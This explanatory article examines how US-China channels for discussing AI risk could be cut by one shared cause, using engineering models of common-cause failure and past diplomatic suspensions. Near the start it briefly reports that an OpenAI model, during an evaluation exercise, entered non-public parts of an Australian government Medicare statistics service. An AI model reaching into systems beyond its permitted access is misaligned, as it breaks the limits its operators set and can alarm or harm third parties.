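# How a single shared cause can cut every AI contact channel between rival states

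## The AI contact channels between the United States and China, and what it means for them to fail together

The United States and China discuss the risks of artificial intelligence through a small number of channels, at least six as of December 2026. A channel is any recurring or standing means by which people in rival states can exchange information, such as a formal dialogue between ministries, a line for emergency messages, or a regular meeting of professors. Some of the US-China channels connect the two governments directly, and others connect universities, think tanks and scientists.

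Having several channels protects against a loss of contact only if they stop for different reasons. Professors can carry on if the governments stop talking, and one think tank can replace another that runs out of money. But many channels depend on permission from the same office, visas from the same consulate, or the same few organisers, so a single decision can stop several at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure (newer texts prefer "common-cause failure"), and their vocabulary for it applies fairly well to diplomacy.

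### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify channels by who takes part. In Track 1, officials talk to officials. In Track 2, private experts and former officials meet without any serving officials. In Track 1.5, serving officials and private experts meet together.

Officials arrive with instructions and speak carefully because they can commit their governments, which participants in a Track 2 meeting cannot do. R. David Edelman, a former US official, takes part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security co-hosted by Brookings, a Washington think tank. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he said the format lets participants explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability" about whatever comes out. He added that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of one question,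 and that they rely on outsiders who do. He did not claim special access. A Track 2 group can hope to give the governments better ideas than they would otherwise have had, but the governments may ignore them.

### Why rivals want more than one channel

The most urgent use of a channel is to warn. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) recounts how, in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and has good reason to hear the company out. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's servers instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide, perhaps within hours, whether it was an accident or an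 attack. A quick message from Washington could have settled the question if Beijing believed it.

Getting a rival to believe a message is harder than delivering it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, where she is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy, has warned that a state could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, according to a May 2026 summary in the newsletter aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident and no common understanding of how to respond to one. An alarm line cannot create that understanding during an emergency, but people who meet regularly and have already argued over what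 the other side means by its terms can build some of it beforehand.

Unofficial channels can also prepare agreements. The two governments held one round of official AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar and former US official, called it "shambolic" in the same podcast, because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve. Yet aisafetychina credits those talks with producing an agreement later that year on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Both judgements could be right, since a bad first meeting can still start discussion of a subject. Hass wanted groundwork, and unofficial channels can do part of it by finding out early which topics the other side is willing to discuss.

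Both governments also have a less cooperative motive for talking. Former officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argued that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Each government therefore has reason both to want the talks and to watch closely whom it sends.

How well one channel can replace another depends on what it is used for. A professor who loses access to one dialogue can often make the same argument in another. But in an emergency, that professor cannot speak for the US government by phoning a colleague in Beijing, however well the two know each other. So there are fewer real backups for warnings than there are channels.

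### The channels in December 2026

| Channel | Track | Who runs it | Start | Latest meeting found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI dialogue | 1 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session | Leaders agreed on it in May 2026 | New York, September 2026 |
| AI incident channel | 1 | Not public | Leaders agreed on it in September 2026 | Still being set up in November 2026 |
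| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security | 2 | Brookings Institution; Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | 2019 | No date found for the last round |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | 2 | Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation | October 2023 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
| Asia Society dialogue | 1.5 | Asia Society, a non-profit organisation based in New York | No date found | No date found |
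| Digital economy dialogue | 2 | National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit organisation based in New York | No date found | No date found |

The International Dialogues bring together senior AI scientists from China and the West. They first met at Ditchley Park in England, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024, before the Shanghai meeting. The Brookings–Tsinghua group works closer to defence policy. Its American and Chinese members appeared together at a United Nations conference in Geneva in mid-2026, which shows that they were still in contact, although this was a public panel and not a closed round of the dialogue.

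Funding is the hardest detail to establish. The two governments pay for their own channels. Brookings names no funder for its dialogue with Tsinghua and says the institution as a whole has "a diverse array of funders". The private channels share some participants and backers, so six channels listed separately may represent fewer than six independent efforts.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, after two years without official contact on AI. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, aisafetychina reported at the time, but they took about four months. The session was part of a trade negotiation. Bessent and He held it in New York at the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to CCTV News'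 *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry's spokesperson said follow-up work would go through the same mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) also reported.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Both governments then published their versions of what the leaders had agreed, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted together. Both texts include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents, but their wording differs. The White House calls AI "Super Intelligence" and the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The leaders also agreed on a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries,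 which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported alongside the AI agreement.

Whether the November exchange took place is unclear. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning answered neither question and referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 10 November the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, described conversations "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later EconoTimes noted that the governments had still not announced a date. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.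 relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer communication on AI safety but does not mention a dialogue session. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next round. No report of the exchange taking place had turned up by early December.

The silence is weak evidence that the promised exchange did not happen. Rubio's remark suggests that lower-level officials were talking without any announcement, and the White House may count such contact as the exchange. The silence also does not point to a breakdown in the trade talks that include the dialogue. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the new US–China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

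Even less is public about the incident channel. Bessent told members of the National Committee on US–China Relations in November that the two capitals were setting up a direct link so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. EconoTimes found that neither government has disclosed who would answer. It is also still unclear which incidents would justify a call, a gap Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* the day after the summit. As of December 2026, the two governments have only agreed to build the channel, so it does not count as a working backup.

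### Root cause and coupling factor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactor safety, has long collected records of equipment that failed together. Its guidance distinguishes the root cause of each such event from the coupling factor. The root cause is whatever disabled the equipment, and the coupling factor is whatever the equipment had in common that let one cause disable all of it.

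Relief valves are a good example. They open by themselves when the pressure in a pipe or vessel passes a set value, letting fluid out before something bursts. Designers fit two so that the plant can survive the loss of one. But if technicians set both valves by the same written calibration procedure, and it contains a wrong figure, both will stay shut at the pressure where they should open. The root cause is the error in the procedure, and the coupling factor is the use of one procedure for both valves. If the plant had used separately written procedures, the same error would have disabled only one valve.

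Neither valve is broken, and a technician who checks either one against the faulty procedure will pass it. The fault can stay hidden for years until the pressure rises, and then it shows in both valves. They don't have to fail at the same instant. The regulator's analysts ask whether both were out of action within the same period, when the plant might have needed them both.

Suppose the United States and China hold two dialogues on AI. A think tank runs one, on military uses, with former generals and diplomats. A scientific academy runs the other, on how to test new models. The dialogues have different funders and no participants in common. On one side, however, which could be either country, every delegate works for a state institution and needs permission from the same government office to attend. When the office stops granting permission, both dialogues stop. The root cause, meaning the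 event that disables a channel, is the office's decision. The coupling factor is the requirement that that country's delegates to both dialogues apply to the same office.

The split is useful because different people control the two parts. The organisers of the dialogues can do little about the office's decision, but they may be able to reduce the coupling, for instance by inviting some delegates who have retired from state service, if the rules exempt retirees from needing permission.

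The office is a shared dependency, meaning a person, permission, organisation, place or source of money that two or more channels need to work. It is also a single point of failure, because its loss alone stops every channel in the set. Whether it is a single point of failure depends on which channels the set includes. If a third dialogue were added whose delegates needed no one's permission, the office would still be a shared dependency of the first two, but it would no longer be a single point of failure for all three.

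A wrong figure in a valve calibration procedure is a mistake, but a government office may refuse permission in order to stop several dialogues. When the root cause is deliberate, the person behind it can look for the coupling factor and use it.

### Coincidences and cascades

Two channels can stop meeting in the same month without a common-mode failure, for example if one dialogue's grant runs out while another's convener falls ill. The failure is common-mode if both channels would have kept going without the suspected cause. If removing that cause would have saved only one of them, the timing was a coincidence. Timing alone is weak evidence here, because two dialogues that each hold one or two rounds a year will often both be quiet for several months when nothing is wrong with either.

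In a cascade, the failure of one channel brings down the next, even if no outside event strikes both. The official dialogue and the incident channel could fail in this way. In October, Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out likely business for the November exchange, including which incidents each side should report, how quickly, and what information they should share. If the exchange does not meet and nobody settles those rules elsewhere, the incident channel will have no rules to operate by.

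The same two channels could also fail together from a single cause, which is called a common-mode failure. The dialogue is part of the trade consultations. Bessent, who leads those consultations for the United States, also worked on creating the incident channel in the meetings before the September summit, as Berkowitz reported. If the incident channel also becomes part of the consultations, a government that broke them off could lose both channels. This is an inference, since neither government has disclosed where the channel will sit. The consultations are under pressure because the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng.

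The two failures would look the same from outside, with no dialogue and no working line, but they need different repairs. Officials could prevent the cascade by settling the reporting rules by letter or at another meeting, so that the line no longer depends on the dialogue. This would not protect either channel from a breakdown in trade talks. To keep a channel open through such a breakdown, officials would have to move at least one of the two to a ministry that takes no part in the talks.

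Between May 2024 and the leaders' agreement in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risk, but the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued. A lapse in Track 1 talks therefore does not always end Track 2 dialogue. This is much weaker evidence about whether a single cause could end both, because nothing in the record suggests that either government tried to stop both during those two years.

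## Why adding channels helps less than it seems: the probability of joint failure

### The product rule

Two failures are independent if one makes the other neither more nor less likely. If two channels each have a 20% chance of failing in any given year, the first fails in about 200 years out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, the second fails in a fifth of those 200 years, just as it does in a fifth of the other 800. Both therefore fail in about 40 years out of 1,000, or 4%. A third independent channel with the same chance of failure would fail in a fifth of those 40 years, so all three would fail in about eight. In general, if each of n independent channels fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pⁿ.

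If each of five channels independently has a 20% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all five fail that year is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in three thousand years. The 20% is invented, since nobody has measured how often AI contact channels fail. The example also assumes that a failed channel stays closed until the end of the year, so channels that fail in different months still end up closed at the same time.

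### The beta factor

The product rule underestimates the probability of joint failure because it leaves out shared causes. Engineers account for these causes with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failure probability that comes from causes that stop all the channels together.

A channel then has a probability βp of failing through a shared cause and (1 − β)p of failing for reasons of its own. If the shared cause strikes, every channel fails, and this has probability βp. The channels can also all fail separately in the same year, and by the product rule this has probability ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. The chance of losing every channel is roughly the sum:

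βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The sum is very slightly too high, because it counts twice the rare years in which both things happen.

Suppose β is 0.1, another invented figure, so that a tenth of each channel's failure probability comes from the shared cause. With p still at 0.2, the shared cause has a probability of 0.02, and each channel has a further 0.18 chance of failing on its own. For five channels, the formula gives a joint failure probability of 0.02 + 0.18⁵, or about 0.0202. This is about 63 times the probability for independent channels, and all five channels would fail together about once in fifty years.

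| Number of channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0524 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0258 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.0210 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.0202 |
| 6 | 0.000064 | 0.0200 |

Even with the shared cause, a second channel is well worth having, since it cuts the chance of losing every channel from 20% to about 5%. But a sixth channel lowers that chance only from 2.02% to 2.00%, whereas if failures were independent it would cut the chance to a fifth of its value with five channels. Increasing the number of channels, n, shrinks only the term for separate failures and leaves βp unchanged, so the probability of joint failure cannot fall below βp.

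Making each channel more reliable may not lower the minimum probability of losing them all either. Suppose the organisers of all five channels secure longer grants, train a deputy for each convener and book spare venues, and so halve each channel's chance of failing from 0.2 to 0.1. These measures don't affect the shared cause, which still has a probability of 0.02. That is now a fifth of each channel's failure probability, so β has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance of losing all five channels has barely fallen, from 0.0202 to 0.0200.

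Halving the probability of the shared cause instead, from 0.02 to 0.01, would cut the chance of losing all five channels by about half, to roughly 0.0102. Each channel's chance of failing would drop only from 20% to 19%, a change its organiser would never notice. A funder who judges each dialogue by its own record therefore has little reason to pay for the repair that would help most.

### Causes that stop some channels but not all

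Many shared causes stop some channels but not others. If one government refused visas to the other country's scientists, meetings in person would stop, but a telephone line between two ministries would keep working. The beta-factor model cannot represent such a cause, so an analyst must treat the visa refusal either as stopping every channel, which overstates the danger, or as several unrelated failures, which understates it.

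The alpha-factor model deals with this by sorting failures according to how many components each one disabled. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it in its own models of reactors. In a handbook for its analysts, the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the factor αₖ is the probability that a failure event in a group of m similar components disables exactly k of them. Analysts estimate it by counting. If nₖ is the number of recorded events that disabled k components, then

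αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

There are three main ways to lose all three channels. Each can fail by itself in the same year, one cause can stop two while the third fails by itself, or one cause can stop all three. Let Q₁ be the probability that a given channel fails by itself, Q₂ the probability that one cause stops a given pair, and Q₃ the probability that one cause stops all three. The handbook's formula then reduces to Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃, where the middle term is multiplied by 3 because three channels make three pairs.

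This example keeps each channel's total failure probability at 20% and the probability of a cause that stops all three at 0.02, then adds an invented probability of 0.01 for a cause that stops each pair. Every channel belongs to two pairs, so its probability of failing by itself is 0.16. Three separate failures contribute about 0.0041 to the probability of losing all three channels, a lost pair plus one separate failure contributes 0.0048, and the fully shared cause contributes 0.02. The total is about 0.029, against 0.026 in the beta-factor model. The fully shared cause still contributes the most, but failures involving a partly shared cause now contribute more than three separate failures.

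The alpha-factor model requires counts of past failures, grouped by how many components failed together. According to the NRC, the simpler beta-factor model may be useful where such data are limited or missing. They are missing for diplomatic channels, so the beta-factor model is the better choice, if only because it requires guessing fewer values.

### Shared causes in nuclear plants

Engineers have counted shared causes most carefully in nuclear reactors. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at US plants for the NRC. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates events over five periods between 1997 and 2020, 405 in total. Only 69 of these, about one in six, were complete failures of the whole group of components, which is why the NRC wants a model that accounts for partial failures.

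The number of these events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. The counts alone cannot show whether plants removed shared weaknesses or had fewer failures of every kind.

For a pair of motor-driven pumps that should start on demand, α₂ is about 0.011, meaning that about 1.1% of failures take out both pumps. The share varies with the type of cause. Ma and colleagues give about 1.5% for design errors, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes, which include debris, fire and abnormal temperatures. It makes sense that a problem in the pumps' surroundings more often affects both. A political crisis is also a problem in the surroundings, so it would probably stop more channels than a convener's retirement would, though no one has the figures to check this.

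Even a β of one in a hundred, close to the figure for the pumps, would raise the joint failure probability in the five-channel example to about 0.0023, seven times the figure for independent channels.

Different kinds of equipment can also have a small part in common. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, some pumps that feed water to the steam generators run on electric motors and others on turbines, so a fault in the motors should leave the turbine pumps working. But in 1998 the packing, which seals a pump around its shaft, failed in both kinds of pump. Likewise, two dialogues that differ in topic, funder and membership can share one travel office.

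Separation reduces the risk of joint failure. In a preliminary review of its database, the NRC found that only about 10% of common-cause events involved similar components in different reactor units. Until better estimates exist, its analysts multiply the usual common-cause factors by 0.1 when the components belong to different units. But the database records events unit by unit, so it may miss some failures that crossed from one unit to another.

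### Independent programmers and shared cables

Equipment in one plant shares a building and a maintenance crew, but people who work separately might be expected to fail separately. Software engineers built N-version programming on that expectation. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions at once and accepts the majority's answer. With three versions, two sound ones outvote a faulty one. Researchers proposed the method in 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and it stayed mostly within safety-critical systems because each extra version cost about as much as the first.

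Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the experimenters ran each version on a million test cases. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test case substantially more often than independence would predict.

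The programmers had worked separately, but from the same specification. One plausible explanation for their shared errors is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so people with no contact go wrong in the same places. Two dialogues on AI could likewise fail on the same issues if both take their agenda from the same official statement and leave out whatever it omits.

Supporters of N-version programming fiercely criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Correlated failures make extra versions less valuable than the product rule implies, but the extra versions may still be worth having, as a second channel is in the table. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that engineers should use the method with care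 and include dependent errors in any estimate of its reliability.

Language models have since made extra versions easier to produce, and The Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes them all, the versions share an author, unlike the 27 programs.

Internet providers often lay their fibre in the same conduit, a buried tube or trench, because using an existing one costs far less than digging another. A company that buys connections from two providers, so that one can back up the other, may therefore lose both to a single excavator.

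To find out how often providers share conduits, Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015), in *InterTubes*, mapped the long-distance fibre of 20 providers in the United States. They started with nine providers whose published maps gave exact routes, added eleven whose maps were vaguer, and checked the routes against public records such as permits and leases. The map shows 2,411 links between 273 cities, running through only 542 conduits.

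The first nine providers mapped used 512 conduits. The next eleven added 1,153 links but only 30 new conduits. They used 347 conduits in all and shared 317 of them with at least one of the first nine. The method may exaggerate the sharing somewhat, because the researchers first placed links of unknown route along the nearest known road or railway and corrected them only where the records allowed. They also acknowledge that the map is incomplete. Still, some of the sharing is documented. One public filing shows AT&T, Sprint, CenturyLink, Level 3 and Verizon all using the same route between Los Angeles and San Francisco.

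Each provider made a sensible saving, and none meant to weaken the network. A customer who sees several company names can't easily learn that the cables run side by side. The organisers of a new dialogue have similar reasons to use a convener who already knows the participants and a host who already knows how to obtain the permits. Durairajan and colleagues also calculated that adding fibre along a few well-chosen, unused routes would make the whole network more robust, so where a new link runs can matter more than how many links there are.

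### When extra channels make things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that redundancy can do harm, not just fail to help. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts had called for more guards at nuclear sites in the United States. Sagan warned that more guards might leave the sites less secure, for three reasons. An added component can introduce a fault that brings down all the rest (common-mode error). People may do less because they expect others to act (social shirking). Managers who feel safer may take on more dangerous work (overcompensation).

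Sagan illustrated the common-mode error with aircraft engines. An extra engine makes a plane less likely to be left without a working engine, but more likely to be destroyed by an engine fire. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any new recruit might be an insider who works for the attackers.

For AI dialogues, the equivalent of the fire might be an espionage charge against one participant that leads a government to close every dialogue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each channel has a 0.5% chance a year of producing such a scandal. Adding this risk to the earlier example with β = 0.1 brings the chance of losing every channel to about 4.1% with three or four channels, 4.5% with five and 5.0% with six. Each channel beyond the fourth therefore increases the chance of losing them all.

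Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He accepted that guards affect one another's performance but pointed out that numbers can also help against insiders. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, while one among twenty should make little difference. A larger force can also ensure that nobody performs a critical task alone. His argument works less well for dialogues, because a government can close all twenty over a problem with one, whereas nineteen loyal guards can keep fighting despite a traitor.

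Sagan and Bunn disagreed most sharply about shirking, specifically how much each added guard reduces the effectiveness of the others. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each, and by the product rule at least one of them succeeds 84% of the time. Three guards do slightly worse than two, and six never succeed. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each addition. The force then improves up to five guards, when it succeeds about 92% of the time, and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, its success rate climbs to nearly 100% and stays there. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards and evidently find them useful, but he stressed that no public data could establish the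 shape of the curve. He wanted researchers to collect data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation in which managers hire guards whenever security falls short of a target. If the managers' capacity to supervise guards stays fixed, infiltrators slip in as the force grows. Security rises at first but falls before reaching the target, and the managers respond by hiring still more guards. If supervision grows along with the force, security reaches the target and stays there.

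Shirking alone did not make the simulated site less secure in the long run, although it wasted guards and worsened the infiltration. That result depends a good deal on Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55%, however large the force. Overcompensation alone did not backfire either, but it led managers to open new risky facilities until they had used up the safety margin, so even a weak enemy eventually became dangerous.

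The simulation uses no data from real sites, so it can't show how often Sagan's common-mode error defeats a policy of adding guards. It shows only that this can happen, and that whether it does depends on supervision. For dialogues, the closest equivalent to supervision is the organisers' ability to vet participants and keep meetings within agreed bounds, which a rapid expansion would strain. Shirking and overcompensation are also easy to imagine in diplomacy. Two think tanks might shirk by each assuming that the other has told the governments about a misunderstanding, and a government that counts six channels to its rival might overcompensate by letting the official one lapse. These are conjectures, and they are less well supported than the arithmetic of shared causes.

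### What does not carry over to diplomacy

The formulas assume that any one surviving channel is enough. Ghaffarzadegan recounts that George Apostolakis, an engineer who also replied to Sagan, doubted whether guards are redundant at all, since a single guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. For an emergency warning, which needs a government's authority, n is at most two, even counting the unfinished incident channel. A larger n makes sense for slower work, such as explaining what each side means by a dangerous capability.

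There is also no failure database to estimate β from. Ma and colleagues had hundreds of recorded events and still expect estimation to become harder as failures grow rarer. Diplomatic records contain far fewer events. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. If a set of channels had a 2% chance a year of failing together, it would still have an 82% chance of going ten years without a joint failure. With a yearly chance of 0.032%, as for five independent channels, that figure would be 99.7%, so ten years without a joint failure barely helps to distinguish the two cases. A list of what the channels share is better evidence, and auditors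 can compile one without waiting for a failure.

The idea of a stable probability is the hardest to apply to dialogues. A pump's failure rate stays much the same from year to year, but the people who can stop a dialogue make choices. Bunn made a similar point about guarding against attackers, who may think of a plan that the designers of the defences missed. An official who wants to end all contact can issue a second order naming any dialogue the first one missed, so β is close to 1 however carefully the organisers have kept their funders and members apart. An official who wants to punish the other side without losing touch can instead exempt one channel.

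A government is also more likely to suspend contact during a crisis, when a misread AI incident would do the most damage. A failure rate averaged over calm years would therefore understate the risk in a crisis. Suspensions differ in this way from a wrong calibration figure, which does not become more likely as the pressure in the pipe rises.

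## Suspending many dialogues at once as a diplomatic penalty

On 5 August 2022 the Chinese government stopped eight kinds of contact with the United States in one announcement. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had just visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Beijing stopped the contacts to punish Washington for the visit, although none of them had caused the dispute.

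### How an unrelated quarrel reaches the dialogues

Governments rarely publish their deliberations about suspending dialogues, but past suspensions suggest how they decide. The offence is usually unrelated to the dialogues, such as an arms sale, a collision between aircraft or a violent crackdown on protesters. The offended government wants to respond publicly within days, but force is dangerous and tariffs would hurt its own companies. Cancelling a meeting needs no legislation, attracts press coverage and lets the government back down later. Any harm comes later and is hard to trace to the cancellation.

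Officials then choose which contacts to stop, and the best targets are those the other side has said it values. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a report from the research service of the US Congress, describes a dispute over whether American officials had given the Chinese military leverage by valuing these contacts too highly. Supporters who praise a dialogue publicly to help secure its budget can therefore also make it a better target.

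A channel can stay closed long after the anger has passed, because restoring contact takes a separate decision and the government that broke it off can leave the terms vague. Kan describes repeated cycles in which the Chinese military suspended contacts and then used the timing of their resumption as leverage.

When a government suspends many dialogues at once, the root cause is the suspension order. The coupling factor is that government's authority over every official dialogue its employees attend, so spreading the dialogues across different topics, ministries and budgets gives little protection.

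### The eight measures of August 2022

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the list in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) while Chinese forces were holding live-fire exercises around Taiwan. The ministry cancelled three military contacts: a talk between theatre commanders, who run each side's forces in a region; the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between the two defence ministries; and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, at which officers review dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. It also suspended talks on climate change and four kinds of cooperation between police, courts and border agencies. It named no condition for restoring any of them.

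*ITOW* (2022), a literal translation by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, makes the military measures look modest. China cancelled a phone call and two meetings but did not withdraw from the maritime agreement. The other five measures paused whole areas of work. The climate talks came back first and the commanders' call was among the last to return, although a cancelled call should be easier to restore than a joint campaign against drug trafficking, since the two sides need only agree on a new date.

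| Contact | Measure | Resumption |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on climate change | Suspended | November 2022 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | January 2024, in Washington |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | Suspended | Leaders agreed in November 2023; a working group met in January 2024 |
| Military maritime safety meetings | Cancelled | April 2024, in Honolulu |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Suspended | Large charter flight in June 2024 |
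| Theatre commanders' talk | Cancelled | September 2024, by video |
| Cooperation against transnational crime | Suspended | No separate date found |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | No date found |

Most of the restarts that can be dated followed a summit. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali in November 2022, their climate envoys, on whom that channel largely depended, began talking again. Military contact did not resume until another summit, near San Francisco in November 2023. Beijing had raised a further objection in late May 2023, when it declined a proposed meeting between the defence ministers, citing sanctions the United States had placed on the Chinese minister, Li Shangfu, in 2018, four years before Pelosi's trip.

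The restart of police cooperation is harder to date, because it can happen without a public meeting. Cooperation was certainly under way by September 2026, when Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reported that the two countries' agencies had jointly solved several recent drug cases.

A single order stopped all eight contacts on one day, but each had to be restarted separately, and the restarts with known dates came between three months and just over two years later. The beta factor covers only the chance that channels fail together, not how long they stay closed, which matters as much to anyone who needs to send a message.

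### Suspensions by both governments since 1989

The United States imposed the longest break that Kan records. On 5 June 1989, the day after Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing, President George H. W. Bush announced the suspension of arms sales and senior military visits. Congress wrote sanctions into law the following February. President Clinton renewed military contact only in the autumn of 1993, and the ban on arms sales still applied when Kan wrote in 2014. A president can quickly lift a suspension imposed by order, but sanctions written into law stay in force until Congress repeals them or a president grants waivers.

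In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, and the Chinese military held its crew of 24 for 11 days. A US Defense Department memo then outlined a full suspension of contact with the Chinese military. The White House objected, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead approved contacts case by case. He ruled out social contacts and visits to China by American ships and aircraft. Formal defence talks resumed in late 2002, but the Chinese military did not consider relations fully restored until Rumsfeld visited in October 2005.

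Paul Haenle, a former White House adviser on China, gives a different account of 2001. In *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (2021), he lists the EP-3 collision among the crises in which China suspended crisis channels, along with the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Both governments may have restricted contact in 2001, but the dated memo and public statements in Kan's account leave little doubt that Washington did.

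China suspended military exchanges after the United States announced arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008, and again after further sales in January 2010. The second suspension was partial. The Pentagon still sent an assistant secretary and the commander of its Pacific forces to a broader government dialogue in Beijing that May, but China declined to host Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who visited the following January.

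Contact can also fade without an announcement. The two militaries held 41 exchanges in 2014 but fewer than 20 a year during Trump's first term, according to Haenle, and in 2019 his administration abandoned a senior security dialogue it had helped set up two years earlier.

The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, used the same penalty against Moscow in February 1980. It suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for six months to protest against the internal exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Unofficial organisers can therefore impose the penalty without a government order. But the academy let individual scientists decide about their own exchanges, and in 1981 a new committee of its members began meeting Soviet scientists to discuss arms control, the subject on which silence was most dangerous.

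After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Washington suspended a commission that Presidents Obama and Medvedev had created in 2009. Its roughly twenty working groups covered subjects as different as nuclear security and health. Sharing a parent body had made the groups easier to organise, but it also meant that one decision could stop them all. NASA broke off most of its own Russian contacts that April but exempted the International Space Station, which had crew members from both countries aboard.

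### A channel that closes when someone needs it

Suspensions tend to come in a crisis, which makes them worse than random failures even if a channel is closed no more often overall.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a crisis occurs in one month out of ten and a telephone line between two ministries is closed 15% of the time. If the closures are random, an official who needs the line in a crisis has a 15% chance of finding it closed. If the line is instead closed in 60% of crisis months and 10% of calm ones, it is still closed 15% of the time overall (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15), but the official is four times as likely to find it closed in a crisis.

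If the same orders close both lines, adding a second line leaves the chance of finding both closed in a crisis at 60%. Multiplying the two lines' average risks gives 0.15², or about 2%, but that calculation assumes the lines close independently.

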